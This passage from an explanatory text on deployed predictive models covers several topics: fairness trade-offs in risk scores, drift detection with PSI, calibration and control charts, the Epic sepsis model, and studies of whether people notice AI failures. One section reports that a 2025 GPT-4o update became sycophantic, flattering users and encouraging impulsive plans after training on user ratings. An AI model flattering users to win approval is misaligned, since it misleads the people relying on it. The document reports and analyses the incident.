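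| The data come from a different population | Courts nationwide use a tool developed in Ohio | Yes, if a person's experience comes from elsewhere |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment | Yes |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rates more Black than White defendants as high-risk | Yes |
| People can't contest the result | Northpointe keeps its weights secret | Partly, because judges give reasons but may have others |
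| People adapt to the measure | Applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Yes |

When groups have different base rates, any imperfect predictor, human or machine, whose probabilities are well calibrated in each group will make unequal errors. Suppose everyone is given either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and both figures are correct on average in each group. In one group, 50 of 100 people score 60%. In another, only 20 of 100 do. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, 33% of the first group score high, compared with 11% of the second. How much this matters depends on the setting. If a high score leads to detention, people in the first group who wouldn't have reoffended are more likely to be detained. If it leads to an offer of help, they are more likely to be offered help they don't need.

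Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, biased and expensive. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly noted in *Loomis* that officials often leave questions such as the length of supervision to a judge's intuition. The evidence on whether people or algorithms predict better is mixed. Most of the bail judges discussed earlier did worse than a simple tool would have done at the same release rate. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

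The reply shows that an imperfect model may still be better than the person it replaces. The organisation may still need to justify the model, because it can repeat one mistake across a whole country, which a single judge can't do. The model also optimises the target its developer chose, while a person can weigh several aims in a single case. Wang and colleagues are therefore right to ask for a justification before an organisation uses a model to detain people or take away their benefits. They ask for less where the stakes are low, such as when a travel agency predicts who would like a holiday.

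However, their presumption treats the existing process as the safe default. If a court rejects a risk score for lack of proof and returns to judges who detain more people for no gain in safety, the defendants are worse off. A fairer rule would require evidence for both the model and the process that would replace it, and would compare the two.

There are alternatives to both a model and an unaided official. Wang and colleagues suggest published rules that people can understand in advance, or a lottery among qualified applicants when there are too few places. A lottery would be a bad way to set bail, but a court could change what it does with the prediction. Wang and colleagues propose helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them because a model predicts they won't appear. If a court sent a reminder to everyone with a moderately high score, a score of 55% for a defendant whose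 true risk was 30% would do no harm, because a needless reminder would cost almost nothing.

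## How a deployed model gets worse, and how monitoring detects it

A model's scores may be safe to act on at launch but unsafe a year later, even if nobody has changed the model. The model reflects how inputs and outcomes were related in the period its training data came from, and that relationship may no longer hold. The people supervising it have to detect the change, often before they know the outcomes of the latest cases.

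### What changes

A deployed model can get worse when its inputs change. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* reports that the average results of two common blood tests rose during the study period, and that doctors prescribed one combination of blood-pressure drugs more often and another less. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* adds that scanning equipment and protocols change. A model may also have to score kinds of patient that were rare in its training data.

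The outcome a model predicts can also become more or less common. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then used where 20% do. Suppose the model gives a patient a 40% risk. If patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, the correct risk in the second is 60%, because the baseline odds of sepsis are 2.25 times as high there. The model underestimates every patient's risk, although its AUC is unchanged.

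Third, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome can change. A new drug may make a set of symptoms much less dangerous. Doctors may also redefine the outcome, as they have done twice for sepsis since 1991. A hospital that retrains its model after a redefinition needs to relabel its old records, or the model will learn from both definitions.

Some changes come from laboratories, software or the model itself rather than from patients. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal result of 1 becomes 88. A records upgrade may delay test results by half an hour, so that the model scores patients without them. The vendor may replace the model without telling anyone, so the hospital's validation applies to a model it no longer uses. The model's predictions can also change later data, because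 staff act on them and alter the outcomes.

Several of these changes can happen at once. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a national risk score to find patients likely to be hospitalised or die. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that the score got worse between 2016 and 2021, especially during the pandemic, when outcome rates, laboratory use and the mix of patients all shifted. Hospitalisations and deaths became less common, so more of the patients it flagged were false alarms. The shift also affected a measure of palliative care quality, because the agency used the score to decide which patients to count.

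### Comparing the inputs with a baseline

Comparing inputs is the quickest check because it doesn't require outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scores. The analyst divides an input into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now (*a*) with the share at baseline (*b*):

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

Suppose the hospital with the deterioration score from the earlier example starts admitting older patients.

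| Age | Baseline | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 45–64 | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
| 65 and over | 40% | 55% | 0.048 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.107 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.107 would call for a closer look. The convention doesn't account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 patients this month, the PSI would average about 0.09 by chance even if nothing had changed. A small clinic that followed the convention would get many false alarms.

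The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can be used instead. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and needs no bands. *AEGIS*, a framework for supervising medical AI that its developers tried on public sepsis data, uses this test to calculate a drift score and raises an alarm at 0.90. It also corrects for the number of tests. Without this correction, a hospital that tested 60 stable inputs at the 5% level would expect three false alarms. Large samples are also a problem, because with a million patients even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

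These methods detect changes in the inputs, which don't always make the model less accurate. The model may work just as well for 80-year-olds as for 50-year-olds, in which case the shift behind the PSI of 0.107 is harmless. Accuracy can also fall while every input looks the same. If a new treatment halves the danger of a given set of symptoms, patients still arrive with those symptoms in the same proportions as before, so the PSI stays at zero. Checking one input at a time also misses changes in how inputs combine. For example, the share of patients on each of two drugs may be steady while the share taking both doubles.

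The hospital can compare the model's scores in the same way. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a method by Roschewitz and colleagues that uses shifts in a model's predictions to detect changes in how scanners acquire images. Comparing scores gives most weight to the inputs that affect them, but it still can't show whether the new scores are wrong.

### Tracking calibration and discrimination separately

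Once outcomes are known, the hospital can measure performance directly, but it needs more than one metric. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data from 2016 and 2017, and averaged 0.875 on patients from 2018 to 2023. But the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

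A hospital predicts how many beds it will need by adding up its patients' probabilities of admission. If 200 patients arrive and each probability is 3.7 percentage points too high, the total is 7.4 beds too high, even though the patients are still ranked correctly by risk. AUC measures only that ranking, and a manager who watched nothing else would have thought the model was improving.

Analysts often summarise calibration with two numbers, the intercept *α* and the slope *β*, by fitting

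log-odds of the outcome = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the prediction

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means all the predictions are too high. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, patients given a 90% risk actually have about an 83% risk, and patients given a 10% risk have about a 17% risk.

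The calibration slope and intercept indicate different faults. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) simulated outcomes that became steadily rarer or more common. The slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but without updates the model's intercept moved further from 0 at each check. Recalibrating the model every quarter, which adjusts its probabilities but keeps its ranking, worked best when outcomes were becoming rarer, while refitting the whole model worked best when they were becoming more common.

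Real models often show the same pattern. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination held steady while calibration got worse. The change can be small, though. A cardiovascular model in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) began to overpredict only slightly as heart disease became less common in British general practice. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 did somewhat worse on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

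Discrimination can fall as well. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that, without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the bed error was 1.78. Monthly retraining did almost as well over the whole period.

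A model that overestimates risk on one ward and underestimates it on another can still look well calibrated across the hospital. Monitoring therefore requires calculating both measures separately for each important group, which takes many more cases.

### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a run of results is worse than chance would explain. The hospital in the earlier example counted missed patients each quarter and investigated if there were more than 40. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same counts but carries evidence forward from one month to the next. The analyst starts the total *S* at zero and updates it each month:

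new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + missed patients − *k*)

About 50 patients deteriorate each month. The model misses about 10 of them if its miss rate is still 20% and about 15 if it has risen to 30%, so a sensible *k* is 12.5, halfway between the two. Suppose the hospital investigates when *S* passes 6.

| Month | Missed patients | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 4.0 |
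| 4 | 15 | 6.5 |

The chart raises an alarm in the fourth month. The quarterly count would have been exactly 40 after three months, which is not over the limit, so the hospital would have waited until at least the sixth month. On average the difference is smaller. By a standard approximation, the chart takes about three months to detect a rise to 30%, and the quarterly count takes about four, or longer if the rise starts partway through a quarter. Each method raises a false alarm roughly once a decade.

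A CUSUM chart works best for the size of change the analyst designed it to detect. If the miss rate rose only to 24%, the average month would have 12 missed patients, which is below *k*, and the chart could take years to signal the change. The chart also compares the model only with its own baseline, so it won't detect a model that was bad at launch and stays equally bad. An analyst who updates the baseline every few months may hide a slow decline by treating each drop in performance as normal.

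### How many labelled cases it takes

With many models, a hospital or company doesn't automatically find out whether an output was right, for example whether a chatbot's summary was accurate or whether a scan rated clear contained a small tumour. To measure accuracy, it has to pay people to label a random sample by deciding what the right output would have been.

The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a model's accuracy at launch was *p*<sub>0</sub> and the organisation wants to detect a fall to *p*<sub>1</sub>. The number of cases it needs is approximately

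*n* = [(*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]²

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 if the organisation accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives (0.794 / 0.05)², or about 250 cases.

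That is manageable for most organisations, but the number grows quickly when the question gets harder.

| What the organisation wants to detect | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 85% | About 250 |
| The same, if reviewers mislabel 5% of cases at random | About 400 |
| The same, if the 90% also comes from a sample of that size | About 540, plus 540 at baseline |
| A fall from 90% to 88% | About 1,470 |
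| A fall from 90% to 85% in a group that is 5% of cases | About 5,000 overall |

The second row assumes a yes-or-no task. Reviewers sometimes mark right outputs as wrong and wrong outputs as right, so the 5-point fall appears as a 4.5-point fall, with more noise. The last row assumes that the organisation samples from all cases. If it records who belongs to the group, it can label only that group's cases, which can save a lot of work, but it still has to wait for 250 of them to arrive.

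The wait for enough cases is often the bigger problem. If a clinic sees 400 patients a month and 5% belong to a particular group, it sees 20 patients a month from that group. Collecting 250 cases would take more than a year, and if each outcome took two months to confirm, the clinic would learn of a decline in accuracy nearly 15 months after it began. By then the model would have made about 15 more errors in that group than at its earlier error rate, or more if the decline continued. Small groups may therefore need a rule that a few serious errors are enough to start an investigation, even without statistical proof.

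### When treatment hides what the model is doing

When staff act on a model's warnings, the outcomes can make the model look less accurate than it is, and this effect grows as their response improves. Suppose the hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without early treatment. Nurses treat them early, which halves the risk, and only 20 deteriorate. The model then appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. Its AUC may fall too, because correct warnings look like false alarms when treatment prevents the deterioration.

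If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If staff give early treatment only to patients above 30%, the next 100 patients like this won't get it, and 40 will deteriorate instead of 20. Another round of retraining might then raise the estimate to 40% again, and the hospital would alternate between giving these patients early treatment and withholding it.

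Treatment can also hide a real decline in the model's accuracy. If the patients' untreated risk rose to 80% and treatment still halved it, 40% would deteriorate, as the model predicted. The model would look perfectly calibrated to the hospital even though it was underestimating the untreated risk by half.

This problem differs from the self-fulfilling predictions discussed earlier, in which withholding care makes a poor prognosis come true. It matters particularly for automatic updating, because a method that closely follows the latest outcomes will adjust to the effects of treatment as readily as to real changes in risk. Automatic updating can otherwise work well. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) reports that continuously updating a model of chronic lung disease raised its average AUC from 0.904 to 0.925 and greatly improved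 its calibration.

Statisticians have proposed several corrections. One is to estimate what would have happened without treatment by comparing treated patients with similar untreated patients. If staff treated 80 of the 100 patients and left 20 untreated for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a busy shift, about eight of the 20 would deteriorate and the hospital would correctly estimate the rate at 40%. But nurses are more likely to skip treatment for patients who look well. If, as a result, only four of the 20 deteriorated, the estimate would be 20% and the correction would have achieved nothing. The hospital can adjust for differences it recorded, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression. If staff treat every flagged patient, the hospital has no untreated patients to compare them with.

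The hospital could remove the bias by randomly withholding the score for a small share of patients. In the example, though, hiding the score for 100 high-risk patients could lead to 20 avoidable deteriorations if nurses didn't spot the danger themselves. Withholding the score is hard to defend when the treatment is known to work, but much easier when nobody knows whether the alerts help.

A third approach uses evidence from trials. If trials show that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can double the observed 20% to estimate an untreated risk of 40%. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the trial result, and the treatment may have a smaller effect on a busy ward. The hospital could also compare its results with the baseline it collected before staff could see the scores, or with a similar hospital that doesn't use the model. Both comparisons take little work, but they are imperfect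 because patients change over time and differ between hospitals. A hospital that can't do anything better should at least avoid retraining the model on treated patients as if nobody had treated them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, introduced a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis despite raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

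In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to the way Epic defined sepsis, so drift doesn't seem to have caused it. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The researchers used a different definition and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted, when a warning may be correct but doesn't help the patient.

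A control chart that started at launch would probably have missed this failure, because the model may have been equally poor throughout. A hospital could have found it only by testing the model on its own patients, using a definition of sepsis that its doctors accepted. The Michigan result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model from studies covering 922,754 cases, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

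Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have to assess four to eight patients to find one case. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

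The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could therefore miss far more patients, or raise far more false alarms, than it expected.

Measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a version of the new model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Testing each hour whether the recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

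The first method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. The second better reflects what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time window. An analyst who switched methods could report a large decline in a model that hadn't changed, so successive reports need to use the same method.

Alerts may help create the outcome they predict. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model's launch, which suggests that any such effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the historical rates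 may include the same effect.

### Four hospital systems after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

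| System | AUC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly failed first. The calibration slope fell well below 1 within six months, while the AUC fell by only 0.01. Kopanitsa concludes that watching the AUC alone would have delayed detection. Watching calibration alone is also risky, because system D's AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

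The share of missing inputs was a useful early sign of worsening calibration. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or data arrived late, but was only weakly related to changes in patients' demographics. In A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, results of unfinished laboratory tests and notes that staff hadn't yet completed. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, while outcomes took one to three days to become available for A and up to eight weeks for C.

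This evidence comes from only four systems in one organisation, and it doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Two things that both get steadily worse after launch will tend to be correlated, although Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allowed for time and still found the association. Treatment is another possible explanation. The calibration intercept became negative in all four systems, as one would expect if staff acted on high scores and prevented some of the outcomes. Kopanitsa acknowledges that treatment can distort the outcomes used to check a model. Counting missing inputs avoids most of this distortion but only reveals a problem with the data, so the hospital still has to check whether predictions have got worse.

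### Language models that changed without warning

Language models are harder to monitor because one model does many tasks, few of those tasks have a recorded outcome, and developers update the models often. Two companies have published unusually detailed accounts of faults that their tests missed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that used to keep sycophancy in check.

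OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because people often like flattery, so sycophancy could raise the model's ratings.

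Users soon complained publicly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day. It later said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, block a launch if the model behaved badly even when its metrics were good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had released this one without much explanation because it expected few people to notice.

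Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. The faults were in the systems that run the models, and no new model was involved. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in software that helps choose each next word.

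The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

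The first fault was hard to detect at the start. If Claude normally answered 90% of test questions correctly and got every affected question wrong, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 89.3%. By the sample-size formula, Anthropic would have needed about 11,000 questions to detect that drop reliably. The real effect was probably smaller, since many affected answers would still have been acceptable. The test questions would also have had to go through the same faulty servers as customers' requests.

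Anthropic reversed or corrected the faulty changes and said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build better tools for investigating complaints. A business that uses such a model can ask for a version that won't be updated, which would protect it from an update like OpenAI's but not from faults like Anthropic's, where the model stayed the same and the systems running it changed. It can also send the model the same few hundred questions from its own work every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. This should reveal a large change in how the model handles those questions, but would probably miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

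## Whether the people who use a model can notice that it is failing

An organisation that doesn't monitor its model depends on users to notice when the model gets worse. Users can also help an organisation with good monitoring, because they see each output on the day it appears, while a count of errors may take months to show a decline. To notice a failure, users need something to compare the output with, such as their own judgement, a separate record or the eventual outcome.

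### An AI that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people notice a medical AI getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendation. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in their first years of practice and only 11 were experienced doctors.

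The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, a form of cognitive forcing.

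Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half the recordings in each block were normal, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The later recordings don't seem to have been harder. Some participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, and those first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. These participants gave up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

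Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so. Some of the 18 may have been guessing what the question was about, and the experiment had no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable to show how common such guesses were. Anyone who fully understood what was happening in the last block could have got every answer right by reversing the AI's recommendation.

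Cognitive forcing didn't help, although it had reduced over-reliance in the earlier experiment on meals. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but a rough calculation for the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this is only weak evidence that cognitive forcing reduced accuracy.

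### Why people doubted themselves first

Participants rated their confidence in their own answers and their trust in the AI. Among those who first answered unaided, confidence in those answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI was significantly lower only in the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

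Such doubt would have been reasonable at first. Let *h* be a doctor's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in this share of cases:

*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the four blocks would look like this:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Share in which the doctor is right |
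|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

In the first block, the doctor is wrong in most of her disagreements with the AI. If she believes the AI is 96% accurate, she should expect to be wrong in 86% of them, so each disagreement gives her good reason to doubt herself.

Disagreements become more common as the AI gets worse, but she can't tell from their number whether the AI's accuracy has fallen or her own has, because the formula gives the same result if *h* and *a* are swapped. Disagreement in 44% of cases could mean that the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, or that the AI is still at 90% and her own accuracy has fallen to about 58%. To find out which, she needs other evidence, such as a murmur so clear that she can't be mistaken, or later information about what happened to the patient. Participants in the experiment didn't see the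 right answers as they went along.

The difference between the results for confidence and trust may also be smaller than it sounds. Across both groups, average confidence after seeing the AI's recommendation fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. But a fall in trust was harder to detect statistically, because participants rated their confidence on every recording and their trust only on every fifth, and because trust varied more from person to person.

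Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. The participants worked on one isolated task in a laboratory and couldn't examine the patient or look up vital signs. The blocks always came in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The results of the last block may come from the wrong recommendations, the mismatched pictures or both. A real fault might also be intermittent or subtler than a fall to 0%, and a tired, busy doctor would probably find it harder to spot.

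The blocks were also very short. By the sample-size formula used earlier for labelled cases, a doctor who counted her disagreements would need about 40 recordings to reliably detect a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, so it isn't surprising that few people noticed the problem in the second block. The fourth block is more worrying, because such a doctor would have disagreed with the AI on about eight recordings out of ten.

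A longer period of good performance might have made the failure even harder to notice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time and missed even obvious errors when the systems later gave incorrect guidance. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

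### Why the hotline workers did better

The child-abuse hotline workers coped much better with a faulty tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied their decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch made some database searches wrongly return zero, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were right to treat these calls differently. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

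The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. Workers were less likely to investigate calls marked by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all marked calls.

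The two groups had very different information to work with.

| | Heart-sound study | Child-abuse hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the model's output | The recording, with the patient's age group and sex | The call itself and the family's records |
| What was wrong | The AI's answers | Some of the tool's inputs, which workers could look up correctly elsewhere |
| Experience without the model | Nearly half had no professional experience | Workers had learned to decide without a score |
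| What the researchers measured | Accuracy, and whether people noticed the decline | Decisions, but not whether people noticed the fault |

Workers can correct individual cases without noticing that the tool is broken, which is why the last row matters. A worker who hears an alarming call and reads a long family history may order an investigation without wondering why the score is so low. She might assume that the tool had made an ordinary mistake in this one case. The study doesn't show that any worker recognised the fault, so it is better evidence that people can protect individual families from a bad score than that they can tell an organisation when its model is failing.

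Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the researchers studied past decisions, so they couldn't test which of the workers' advantages mattered most. They ask whether people hired after the tool arrived, who had never made these decisions without it, would do as well.

### Losing the skill that noticing requires

Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability through regular use of an automated aid, makes a failing model harder to notice because people have less accurate answers of their own to compare with the model's. Suppose the doctor's own accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. If the AI's accuracy then falls from 90% to 60%, her disagreements with it rise only from 42% to 48% of cases. She would need about 420 cases to detect the change reliably, compared with 40 when her accuracy was 80%. If she were only guessing, she would disagree half the time regardless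 of the AI's accuracy.

The best-known evidence of deskilling from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

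Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones) per examination didn't change.

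Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives other possible explanations in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker, another professor of AI, notes on the same page that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

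A change of habit is plausible. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can count on an AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

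A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

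| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, as one might expect if the AI had no lasting effect. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so a modest change in that group could have gone undetected.

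The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it and therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced ones, a similar loss in Norway wouldn't have shown up. The experienced Norwegian doctors also hadn't found more growths with the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

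AI might even help some people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists. Overall, the evidence is too mixed to say that regular use of AI usually makes doctors worse, but it gives hospitals a good reason to measure how well their doctors work without AI.

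### Agents that act in many steps

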